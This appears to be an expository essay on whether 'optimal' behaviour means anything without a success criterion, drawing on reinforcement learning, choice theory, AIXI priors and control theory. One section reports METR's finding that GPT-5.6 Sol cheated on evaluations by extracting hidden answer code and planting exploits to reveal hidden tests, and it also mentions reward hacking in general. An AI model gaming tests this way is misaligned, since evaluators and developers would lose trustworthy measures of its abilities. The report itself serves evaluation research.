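# Whether "optimal" behaviour is meaningful without a specified success criterion

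## What "optimal" means and what it depends on

In decision theory, economics, control engineering and machine learning, a behaviour is optimal when no available alternative does better by some standard, such as profit, fuel burned, games won or offspring raised. Usually someone specifies the standard before the search for the best behaviour begins. For example, an engineer chooses a quantity to minimise, and an algorithm looks for the controller that keeps it lowest. But biologists, psychologists and AI researchers also call behaviour optimal when nobody has specified a standard. A biologist may call a bird's foraging optimal, and an AI researcher may call a language model (a program trained to predict and produce text) optimal for a reward that no developer gave it. Whether such statements mean anything depends on what "optimal" requires.

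Optimality is a relation with four places. A behaviour is optimal among a set of alternatives, in an environment, by a criterion, which is the standard that ranks the alternatives. In symbols, if $J(b, e)$ is the score of behaviour $b$ in environment $e$, then $b^*$ is optimal in the set $B$ when

$$J(b^*, e) \ge J(b, e) \quad \text{for every } b \in B.$$

A commuter cycles to work along a canal. The canal path may be the fastest cycling route on a dry day. It may not be the fastest option if the commuter can also take the train, and it certainly isn't when the canal floods. If the commuter ranks routes by scenery instead, the path may again be the best. Someone who calls it "the optimal route" leaves the listener to infer the alternatives, conditions and criterion, which the listener can usually do in ordinary conversation.

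An optimal behaviour need not be good, because it only has to be the best of the available options. A clear criterion also does not guarantee that an optimum exists. If the task is to name as large a number as possible, no answer is optimal, because adding one to any answer gives a larger number.

### Policies, rewards and returns

Most of the exact vocabulary for optimal behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn behaviour by trial and error from numerical rewards. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (1996), sets out the standard model. At each time step, the environment is in some state $s$, the system takes an action $a$ and receives a number called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state, perhaps partly by chance.

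A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives, for each state, the action taken or the probability of each action, $\pi(a \mid s)$. A reward function $r(s, a)$ assigns a number to each state and action. The return is the total reward along one run, and the most common way of totalling it shrinks later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t .$$

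Because chance affects the run, a policy is usually scored by its expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$, which is the average return over all the runs it might produce. A policy is optimal if no available policy beats it: $J(\pi^*) \ge J(\pi)$ for every $\pi$ in the set $\Pi$ of available policies. All four places of the relation are now filled, and the reward function is only part of the last one, the criterion $J$.

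With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. A constant reward $c$ received forever adds up to the finite total $c/(1-\gamma)$. Without discounting, any two policies that keep earning would both total infinity. Kaelbling and colleagues say $\gamma$ can be read as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a mathematical trick to keep the sum finite. The choice matters because a survival probability is a fact about the environment, which someone could measure and get wrong, while an interest rate expresses a preference for early reward. If $\gamma$ is only a trick, nothing outside the mathematics determines whether 0.9 or 0.99 is the right value.

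What a system knows also affects which behaviours are available to it. In the bandit problem, a player has a fixed number of pulls on a row of slot machines, called arms, with unknown chances of paying out. A player who knew the chances would pull the best arm every time. A player who does not know them has to use some pulls to find out, and Kaelbling and colleagues describe how to calculate the best way to do this. The calculation starts from prior probabilities for the payout chances, treats the record of wins and losses so far as the state, and works backwards from the last pull. If every payout chance was equally likely initially, an arm that has paid $w$ times in $n$ pulls has an estimated chance of $(w+1)/(n+2)$ of paying next time. This is 2/3 for an arm with one win in one pull and 1/2 for an untried arm. The resulting strategy is optimal for that prior and that number of pulls, and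 a longer game calls for more exploring. Calling it suboptimal because it sometimes pulls the worse arm compares it with behaviour that the player could not have chosen without knowing the chances.

### Why a stated reward is not yet a complete criterion

Kaelbling and colleagues built a small environment in which people can agree on every reward and still disagree about what to do. The system chooses once, at the start, among three actions. Each leads to a reward that repeats at every step for ever. The first action gives 2 per step after 2 steps, the second gives 10 per step after 5 steps, and the third gives 11 per step after 6 steps. The table shows the value of each action under three common ways of adding up the rewards.

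| Way of adding up | First action | Second action | Third action | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total over five steps | 6 | 0 | 0 | First |
| Discounted total, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 16.2 | 59.0 | 58.5 | Second |
| Long-run average per step | 2 | 10 | 11 | Third |

The discounted figures come from the formula for a constant stream, shrunk by the wait: $2 \times 0.9^2 / 0.1 = 16.2$ for the first action, $10 \times 0.9^5 / 0.1 = 59.0$ for the second and $11 \times 0.9^6 / 0.1 = 58.5$ for the third. Small changes in the parameters are enough to change the winner. At any discount factor below about 0.58 the first action is optimal. From there up to 10/11, or about 0.909, it is the second, and above that the third, so moving from 0.90 to 0.91 changes the answer. Counting undiscounted totals, the second action takes the lead as soon as the horizon grows from five steps to six, and the third draws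 level at sixteen steps and wins from then on. (For a horizon of 1,000 steps the survey names the second action as optimal, but its own payoffs give 9,950 for the second and 10,934 for the third.)

A reward function therefore doesn't determine which policy is optimal without a rule for combining rewards over time. Sometimes the application determines this choice. Kaelbling and colleagues recommend the finite total when the system's lifetime is known, as with a hard deadline. For other cases, they reported that the debate was still open, and each rule has its own oddities. The long-run average ignores any finite stretch at the beginning, so a policy that wastes its first million steps and then earns 11 per step ties with one that earns 11 per step almost from the start. A refinement called bias optimality breaks such ties in favour of the policy with more initial reward.

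Chance raises the same difficulty as time. Suppose one policy earns 10 for certain and another earns 0 or 22 on the toss of a fair coin. The gamble is optimal if the criterion is expected return, at 11 against 10, but the safe policy is optimal if the criterion is worst-case return or the probability of earning at least 10. Expected return is used so habitually that it hardly looks like a choice. A complete criterion therefore needs a reward function and a rule for combining rewards over time and across chance outcomes.

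Ranking policies does not by itself rank the algorithms that learn them. An algorithm that provably reaches the optimal policy eventually may be less useful than one that quickly reaches 99% of the optimum and stays there. Kaelbling and colleagues call the existing measures of learning incompatible and prefer regret, the expected reward lost by running the learning algorithm instead of behaving optimally from the start. Regret is measured against the optimal policy, so it depends on the criterion that made that policy optimal.

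### Soft-optimality

An optimal policy can turn on a very small difference. At a discount of 0.9 the second action beats the third by about one per cent, and a policy that ever takes the third falls short of the optimum. Real choosers mostly spread their choices, and designers of learning systems often want some randomness so that the system keeps exploring. A soft-optimal policy maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$, which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. For a single choice among actions with values $Q(a)$, the quantity to maximise is

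$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(a) + \tau H(\pi),$$

where $\tau > 0$, the temperature, sets how much the bonus counts. The solution makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its value divided by the temperature:

$$\pi_\tau(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b e^{Q(b)/\tau}.$$

To see why, substitute $Q(a) = \tau \log \pi_\tau(a) + \tau \log Z$ into the objective. It becomes $\tau \log Z - \tau \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_\tau(a)}$. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise, so the maximum falls exactly at $\pi = \pi_\tau$. (When later choices follow, $Q$ has to include the later randomness bonuses as well. In the three-action environment there are none.)

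With the discounted values from the table, a temperature of 0.1 gives the second action 99.7% of the probability. At a temperature of 1, the second action has 64% and the third 36%. At 10, they have 51% and 48%, and the first action has just under 1%. The policy that splits 64 to 36 is soft-optimal at temperature 1, but it is not optimal by plain expected return because it gives up about 0.2 of discounted reward. Doubling every reward leaves an optimal policy optimal, but it makes a soft-optimal policy put more probability on the highest-valued action unless the temperature doubles too.

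A variant replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, again measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and weighted by $\beta$. The optimal policy is then $\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\beta}$. Researchers who refer to a language model's implicit reward invert this formula to get a reward from the model's probabilities.

### One set of runs, three marks

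An incomplete success criterion is also a problem for people who only want to measure what a system can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports this figure and explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The evaluators time human experts on each task, fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the task's length, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR designs them to have clear success criteria that a program can check.

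Those criteria did not settle how to score GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, June 2026) reports that METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had evaluated in the same setup. Cheating here means improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what was in the hidden tests.

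METR normally marks cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The 95% interval is 5 to 40 hours for the first figure and 13 to 11,400 hours for the second, and excluding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks. METR also treats anything above 16 hours as unreliable with this set of tasks. The figures therefore cannot be treated as three competing estimates of one ability. Still, sampling error does not explain the gap between 11.3 and more than 270 hours, because the runs are the same and only the marks on some of them differ. A run that finds the hidden answer is excellent if the criterion is passing the tests, but a failure if the criterion is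 solving the task within its rules.

METR had a rule for this in advance, so the criterion was specified, but the result still depends on reviewers spotting the cheating. Some criteria exist only in the judgement of the people who apply them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes a task in METR's November update in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers found none of the designs useful, and they could rank them without a formula for usefulness.

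### Criterion, training signal and goal

METR's rule is an evaluator's criterion, a standard that someone outside the system uses to rank its behaviour. It is easy to confuse this criterion with the training signal, the loss or reward that developers used to change the system's parameters, and to confuse the training signal with a goal that the system itself has. A system has a goal in this sense if it is goal-directed, meaning that it is organised to bring about a certain result and is therefore likely to keep doing so when circumstances change.

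A hypothetical chess program illustrates the difference between a training signal, an evaluator's criterion and a goal. Its programmers train it to predict club players' moves and penalise every error. A tournament organiser then ranks it by games won. If it perfectly reproduces the frequencies of club players' moves, it is optimal by its training signal and mediocre by the organiser's criterion. Neither its prediction score nor its tournament ranking shows whether it has the goal of winning. A better test would change the circumstances, for instance by starting games from positions that club players never reach, and check whether the program still achieves checkmate.

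The training signal can diverge from the evaluator's criterion even when developers design the signal to stand in for that criterion. Many recent gains in AI reasoning came from training that rewards actions that further a measurable outcome. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* notes that such training can also lead to reward hacking, for example finding a hidden answer key. This trade-press article describes a general tendency and does not establish what caused the cheating in METR's runs. METR's post describes cheating as a propensity of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning something the model tends to do, and leaves open whether passing the tests is one of the model's goals.

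### Three claims in one question

Someone who doubts that behaviour can be optimal without a specified criterion may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

One claim, about the concept itself, is that optimality needs some criterion. The three-action environment illustrates this, because without a way of adding up rewards there is no fact about which action is best.

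A much stronger claim is that somebody must have specified the criterion. Among the tracks between two villages, one was the shortest before anybody measured them or cared about length, so a track can be optimal by length even if nobody chose length as the standard. But the tracks also differ in steepness, mud and shade, and they can be ranked by each of these too. The shortest track is not optimal without qualification until something singles out length. If no person did that, anyone who calls the track optimal without qualification has to name something else that did.

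The remaining claim, that an observer can recover the criterion from the behaviour, concerns evidence. Suppose an observer of the three-action environment knows all the payoffs and sees the system take the second action. That choice is optimal under any discount factor between about 0.58 and 0.91, and also under an undiscounted total over any horizon from six to fifteen steps. An observer who does not know the payoffs has far more candidate criteria, including a fitted criterion, which is constructed from the behaviour to make it optimal. Recovery can therefore fail even when a definite criterion produced the choice. It also does not require anyone to have specified a criterion, since an economist can infer a shopper's preferences from a year of purchases without supposing that the shopper ever wrote them down.

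## The argument that nothing is optimal without a criterion

The claim that optimality needs some criterion rests on a short argument:

1. "Optimal" is a superlative. To call a behaviour optimal is to call it the best of those available.
2. A superlative needs an ordering. One tower is the tallest because height puts towers in order.
3. A set of behaviours has no ordering of its own.
4. So a person who calls a behaviour optimal, and neither states an ordering nor relies on the listener to supply one, makes no claim.

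The first premise only restates the definition. The second and third need support, and both have serious replies.

### Why a superlative needs an ordering

In *Good and Evil*, Geach (1956) distinguishes adjectives such as "red" from adjectives such as "big". "This is a red car" splits into two independent facts, that the thing is red and that it is a car. In Geach's example, one person sees the colour of a distant object, a sharper-sighted but colour-blind friend sees that it is a car, and together they know that it is a red car. "Big" does not split this way, because a big flea is an animal but not a big animal. Geach calls such adjectives attributive and argues that "good" is one of them, so two people could not establish that something is a good car by finding out separately that it is good and that it is a car. On this view, a thing can only be good as a particular kind of thing, such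 as a knife or a stomach, and the noun supplies the standard.

"Optimal" works the same way. A grandmother teaching a child chess may find the optimal move, one that forces checkmate in two, and spoil the game for the child by playing it. If "optimal" could be understood apart from its noun, her move would also be the optimal way to entertain a grandchild. Geach similarly remarks that a chess move is a human act, but a good chess move need not be a good human act.

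A word can depend on the noun it modifies without being ambiguous. Geach compares "good" with "the square of". No single multiplier turns every number into its square, yet the phrase always means the same thing and has a definite value once someone supplies a number. "Optimal" likewise means the same for a thermostat as for a foraging bird, although behaviours are ranked differently in the two cases.

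Geach also gives opponents of the argument some support, because some nouns carry a standard that nobody has to state. Anyone who knows what a hygrometer is for knows roughly what makes a good one, and someone who understands cricket can describe a good batting wicket without caring about the game. Other nouns, such as Geach's example "event", mean too little to set a standard. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, but it makes no sense to ask whether it was a good event. "Behaviour" seems to set about as little of a standard as "event". "Braking" and "foraging" set more of one, but whether purpose or history can turn such a noun into a full criterion is a further question. Even a noun that sets a standard usually involves several scales. A car can be good by doing well enough on safety, speed and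 running costs, but to call one car the best, a buyer has to decide how much safety to trade for speed.

Critics of Geach reply that people do use "good" and "bad" without an implied noun. Someone may admit that a landmine is an excellent landmine and still think it a bad thing. Geach would answer that "thing" here either stands in for a more informative noun or hides a misuse of "bad". The critics may well be right about "good", but "optimal" would still need an ordering. If some things are simply better than others, then plain goodness is an ordering, and the optimal behaviour is the one that ranks highest in it.

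### Whether choices can supply their own ordering

Behaviours, like the tracks between two villages, can already be ordered in many ways. This does not refute the third premise, because the set of behaviours alone does not determine which order to use.

A better reply is that the choices themselves can reveal a ranking. Economists who study revealed preference take a shopper's choice of $x$ when $y$ was available as evidence that she ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$. If all of a person's choices are consistent, they yield an ordering that comes from the behaviour alone. One condition economists use to test consistency is that if a person picks only $y$ from a large menu, she must also pick it from any smaller menu that still contains it.

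Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura discuss his main example in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (2008). A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket ($y$) or take nothing ($x$), and she takes nothing. Had the basket held a second apple ($z$), she would have taken $y$. In symbols, where $C$ gives what she chooses from each menu,

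$$C(\{x,y\}) = \{x\}, \qquad C(\{x,y,z\}) = \{y\}.$$

She picks $y$ from the larger menu and rejects it from the smaller one because she would like an apple but thinks it rude to take the last one. Her choices violate the condition, but she isn't confused. Someone who knows only the two lines of symbols cannot distinguish her from a person who chooses at random.

In another of Sen's cases, a person accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The person learns something about the host from the added option. Bossert and Suzumura point out that the person then cares about something other than the objects on the menu. The person may rank tea in a drug-free house above staying at home, and staying at home above tea in a house where people take cocaine. "Tea" could mean tea in either house when it is the only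 thing offered, but it can only mean tea in the second once cocaine is offered too.

Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, replies that such inconsistencies come from poor descriptions of the options. Suppose a polite guest always takes the second-largest piece of cake. When a host adds a new largest piece, the guest switches to the piece that used to be the largest. This looks like a reversal if the options are described only as particular pieces, but not if the descriptions include each piece's rank by size, because the guest takes "the second-largest piece" both times. Neumann allows only non-normative features in the descriptions, so they can include a piece's rank but not a rule of politeness.

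This is the strongest objection to Sen, and it makes the examples less paradoxical, but someone has to decide which features to include. Neumann includes the features that matter to the choice, among them any needed to apply the chooser's rule. An observer who does not know the rule has to guess which features these are. If the observer may include any feature, such as the exact minute of the choice, no option ever appears on two menus, and no sequence of choices can count as inconsistent.

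Bossert and Suzumura instead put the norm into the theory. They list each option the norm forbids, paired with the menu from which it may not be chosen. For the apple guest, the list has one entry, the apple in the one-apple basket. A choice then has to be at least as good as only the permitted options, so a guest who prefers an apple to nothing can leave the last apple and still count as consistent. They prove exactly when some preference can explain a set of choices, given the list. With an empty list, their theory reduces to the ordinary one. Consistency is therefore testable, but the test requires the norm as an input. *Le comportement et le concept de choix* (2013) reaches a compatible conclusion. It questions Sen's claim that no consistency condition binds without exception, but strengthens his claim that such conditions bind only under assumptions about preference.

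Even perfect consistency would not be enough to make behaviour optimal. A chess player who always picks the move that loses fastest never violates a consistency condition. Economists can construct a utility function that this player maximises, but the function describes the player's choices and gives no independent standard for judging them the best.

### Not being beaten on every criterion

Someone who accepts the argument so far may still try to use all criteria at once instead of picking one. Requiring a behaviour to be best by every criterion is too strict, because each criterion has a reverse that ranks the same behaviours in the opposite order, and only a behaviour that ties with all its rivals is best by both. Pareto optimality is a weaker requirement. A behaviour is Pareto optimal if no alternative does at least as well by every criterion in the set and better by at least one.

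With a small set of criteria, Pareto optimality can rule some actions out. Suppose Kaelbling and colleagues' three-action environment had a fourth action, which gives a reward of 1 per step after six steps. It would score 0 on the five-step total, 5.3 on the discounted total and 1 on the long-run average. The second action scores 0, 59.0 and 10, which equals the fourth on the first criterion and beats it on the other two, so the fourth is not Pareto optimal. The original three actions all are, since each scores highest on one of the three criteria. If someone adds a criterion that ranks less reward above more, the fourth action becomes Pareto optimal too.

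Researchers have applied the same idea to agents that must act in an unknown environment, treating the agent's expected return in each possible environment as a separate criterion. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter (2002) treats Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. He proves that any policy that maximises a weighted average of returns, with a positive weight on every environment, is Pareto optimal. If another policy did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, its weighted average would be higher, so the first policy would not have been the maximiser.

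This condition excludes nothing if the set of environments is large enough. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, which are roughly those that a computer program could simulate. They argue by contradiction. Take any policy $\pi$, and suppose some rival does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Then there is a first history of actions and observations, $h'$, after which the two policies act differently in a way that affects their returns. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that replays the observations and rewards in $h'$, then gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the next action is the one $\pi$ takes, and 0 at every later step otherwise.

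The two policies earn the same reward until they first differ, after which $\pi$ earns all the available reward and the rival earns none. So the rival does worse than $\pi$ in at least one environment, which contradicts the assumption. The constructed environment is computable even when $\pi$ is not, because a program for it needs only a finite history and a single action. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". Every policy, even one that does nothing, has enough of them that any rival does worse than it in at least one.

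Leaving out exotic environments would not avoid the result, because a buddy environment isn't especially exotic. It has finitely many states, so the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments, as Leike and Hutter note. Pareto optimality can rule out policies only if we exclude environments in which one arbitrary action decides everything, and excluding them is a decision about which criteria count.

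### Averaging over all criteria

Another way to avoid choosing is to give every criterion equal weight and take the average. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved what happens when one does this for search. A search algorithm looks for a high value of an unknown function $f$ by trying points one at a time, and it may use the values found so far to choose the next point. There are finitely many points and possible values, and no algorithm tries the same point twice. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$, and any sequence $d$ of values found in $m$ tries,

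$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2).$$

Summed over all functions, every algorithm finds each sequence of values equally often, so any score that depends only on the values found has the same average for every algorithm.

A search of three boxes illustrates the argument. Boxes A, B and C each either hold a prize (1) or are empty (0), so there are eight arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes and succeeds by finding at least one prize. The plain searcher always opens A and B. The adaptive searcher opens C first, then A if C held a prize and B if C was empty.

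| Contents of A, B, C | Plain searcher | Adaptive searcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | fails | fails |
| 0, 0, 1 | fails | succeeds |
| 0, 1, 0 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 0, 1, 1 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 1, 0, 0 | succeeds | fails |
| 1, 0, 1 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 1, 1, 0 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 1, 1, 1 | succeeds | succeeds |

Both searchers succeed in six of the eight arrangements. Looking at C doesn't help the adaptive searcher, because each unopened box holds a prize in exactly half of the arrangements that match what the searcher has seen.

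The tie depends on the weights. Suppose the arrangement with a single prize in A comes up half the time and the other seven share the rest equally. The plain searcher then succeeds about 86% of the time and the adaptive searcher about 43%. Equal weights guarantee a tie, but other weights can also produce one. If exactly one box holds a prize and each box is equally likely to hold it, the searchers tie because the weights treat the boxes as interchangeable, and each succeeds two times in three.

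Equal weighting has a similar effect on policies. Suppose every reward $r(s,a)$ is drawn independently from the same distribution with mean $c$. Any policy fixed in advance then has an average expected return of $c/(1-\gamma)$, so all such policies are optimal by this criterion.

One learner can do better than another on average if the environment is stable. Suppose each of two buttons always pays 1 or always pays 0, and the four combinations have equal weight. A player who presses the first button twice earns 1 on average. A player who presses it once, then switches only if it paid nothing, earns 1.25. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that a button keeps paying what it paid before. If the payments could change between presses, and every pattern had equal weight, both players would average 1. Hutter argues more generally that admitting every possible environment leads at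 best to negative results, and that assuming the environment has some structure is more useful.

The no-free-lunch theorem does not imply that all behaviour is equally good in practice, because it ignores how much computation a search takes and leaves out searchers who waste tries by reopening boxes. Weighting all possible problems equally is also not a neutral starting point. It is one of infinitely many possible weightings, and under it the contents of one box provide no information about the others.

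### Weighting by simplicity

The most ambitious proposal keeps all computable environments but gives simpler ones more weight. Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of this kind in 2007, as a formal version of the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Leike and Hutter write the intelligence of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi .$$

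Here $V_\nu^\pi$ is the policy's expected discounted reward in environment $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $w_\nu$ is the environment's weight. The usual choice is $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. A set of weights that assigns every computable environment a positive weight is called a universal prior. Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, is the policy with the highest score. No computer could run it exactly, but it is meant to show what the best possible agent would do.

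The length of a program depends on the language. In the theory, the language is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the machine changes every shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator. For prediction this is tolerable, because a poor choice of machine costs only a bounded number of extra errors. Leike and Hutter show that there is no comparable guarantee for an agent that acts. Their main tool is a universal prior that they call the dogmatic prior. It works as follows:

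1. Choose any computable policy $\pi$ for the agent to obey, a small number $\varepsilon$, and an ordinary universal prior whose mixture of environments is $\xi$.
2. Construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. After the first departure from $\pi$, it pays 0 for ever. Leike and Hutter call this hell.
3. Combine the two as $\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. Every computable environment still has some weight, so this is a universal prior too.
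4. Let the agent follow $\pi$. The environments $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations, so nothing the agent sees changes their relative weights. The probability of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$.
5. Compare the agent's options. A departure from $\pi$ earns nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. If following $\pi$ is worth more than $\varepsilon$, it is the only optimal action.

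With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent assigns about 99% probability to ending up in hell if it departs from $\pi$, so it follows $\pi$ whenever it expects doing so to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent receives a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If $\pi$ gets every third bit right, the dogmatic AIXI does the same and scores 1/3, while a random guesser scores 1/2. The agent makes no mistake by its own prior, but it never tries the actions that would show that departing from $\pi$ doesn't lead to hell.

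The result becomes more general if the agent has a finite lifetime, meaning that rewards after some step $m$ do not count. For every policy, there is then a universal prior under which only that policy's actions are optimal up to step $m$. Because a finite lifetime allows only finitely many histories, a lookup table can hold the policy's relevant actions, and $\varepsilon$ can be smaller than the expected value of obedience after every one of those histories. Leike and Hutter also construct a single prior, the indifference prior, under which all policies are optimal. It scrambles the agent's actions so that they do not affect its expected reward during the first $m$ steps.

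The intelligence measure has the same weakness. Its formula is exact but does not specify which machine defines simplicity, so the scores depend on that choice. AIXI with one universal prior can score almost the minimum on a measure that uses another, and a policy of doing nothing can score almost the maximum on a suitably chosen measure.

One objection is that these priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind them should count as unnatural. But it is hard to define a natural machine. They report that Müller (2010) tried to derive one from how easily universal machines simulate each other, and found that the distribution he needed does not exist. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from a reference machine, but then the reference machine must still be chosen. This rule can also still allow dogmatic machines. For $\varepsilon =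 0.01$, a translator that runs the reference machine on the dogmatic one is at most seven bits long. In the other direction, the upper bound grows with the length of the shortest description of $\pi$, which is very short for a policy like "do nothing".

### What restores content

Restricting the class of environments can make "optimal" meaningful again. Leike and Hutter note that in ergodic Markov decision processes, roughly those in which no mistake is permanent, an agent that maximises expected reward under its prior eventually does as well as one that knew the environment from the start, provided it looks further and further ahead. The prior then affects only how long this takes. The dogmatic prior works by making the agent expect permanent loss, which cannot occur in this class. For sequence prediction, shortening the agent's horizon to a single step also works, because the agent then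 ignores later rewards.

Actual research usually imposes much tighter restrictions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes using Atari 2600 video games to test general ability, with changes in the game score as the reward. A learning program called DQN reached 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games. This definite result depends on the choice of games, the use of the score to define success, and the decision to count games above a threshold. Averaging the raw scores instead could rank programs differently.

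Other researchers keep a broad class of environments but require good performance only in the long run. Leike proves that Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly draws an environment from its current beliefs and acts optimally for that one, eventually approaches the value of the optimal policy. If the environment also lets the agent recover from mistakes, its average regret per step approaches zero. These guarantees do not depend on the exact weights in the prior, which makes them the best candidates for optimality without an arbitrary choice. They still rely on a particular standard, under which any finite amount of early failure is ignored. Leike and Hutter raise a more serious problem with a related long-run standard. An agent can satisfy it by walking into a trap, a region with low rewards and no exit, because doing as well as possible is easy there. The standard can also require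 an agent to explore in ways that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous.

Agreeing on a weighting also makes "optimal" meaningful again. If everyone accepts one machine and one discount rate, $\Upsilon$ has a definite value for every policy, and a policy of doing nothing can no longer be defended by choosing a measure that favours it. The weights are part of the criterion because, when the real environment is unknown, they determine how far good results in one environment make up for bad results in another, just as a discount rate does for early and late rewards. They may seem instead to be beliefs about which environment is real, and observation does correct some beliefs. But the dogmatic agent's observations never count against its prior, because it never takes an action that would test it. An outsider who knows the real environment can say that the agent does badly there, but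 is then judging it by its return in that environment.

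## Why every behaviour is optimal for some criterion

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior makes an arbitrary policy optimal because the agent expects permanent loss if it departs from that policy. Anyone who is free to choose the reward function can get the same result without a prior or an unknown environment. Take any policy $\pi$ that picks a single action in each state, and define

$$r_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

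No policy can earn more than 1 per step, and $\pi$ earns 1 at every step, so its return of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the highest possible. Any policy that takes a different action in a state it actually reaches earns less. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into the same chair leg all afternoon is optimal for the reward that pays 1 for each bump, and it outscores every rival that cleans the floor. (A reward of 0 for everything also makes every policy optimal, but only by making them all tie.)

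The construction must be changed if a run can end early. Suppose a robot's policy $\pi$ is to walk forward, and its third step takes it off a roof, which ends the run. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its return is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$. Another policy walks to the edge, then alternates between stepping back and stepping forward forever. It gets no reward for the backward steps but keeps getting rewards for the forward ones, so its return is about 5.74. Giving a reward of 0 for each action that matches $\pi$ and −1 for each one that doesn't fixes this, because $\pi$ then gets a return of 0, the highest possible for a run of any length.

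Policies that use randomness or memory need a richer criterion. If a policy sometimes takes every action, the 1-or-0 reward gives 1 to all of them and cannot single the policy out, but an entropy bonus can. For a single choice, setting $Q(a) = \tau \log \pi(a)$ in the formula for soft-optimal policies gives back $\pi$. If a robot alternates between turning left and right at the same junction, the reward must depend on the history, because the state at the junction is the same each time. When criteria can use whole histories, randomness bonuses and any numbers, every behaviour is optimal for some criterion. When fewer criteria are allowed, some behaviours may not be optimal for any of them.

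### Which costs a control law can be optimal for

Control engineers studied this question in the 1960s. A control law is a policy for a machine that moves continuously. It sets a control $u$, such as a motor's force, from the state $x$, such as the distance from a target. An engineer usually chooses a cost function first and then derives the control law that minimises it. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse problem of finding all the cost functions for which a given control law is optimal. He solved it for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic cost functions, which are built from squares and products of the variables.

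A small example shows how a sensible-looking law can fail. Let the system be

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x + u .$$

With no control, the error $x$ grows exponentially. Under the law $u = -1.5x$ the equation becomes $dx/dt = -0.5x$, so the error shrinks to zero and the law is stable. Does this law minimise some cost of the form $\int_0^\infty (qx^2 + u^2)\,dt$, which weighs error against effort?

The answer comes from completing a square. Since $\frac{d}{dt}(px^2) = 2px(x+u)$ for any number $p$,

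$$u^2 + (p^2 - 2p)\,x^2 = (u + px)^2 - \frac{d}{dt}\left(px^2\right).$$

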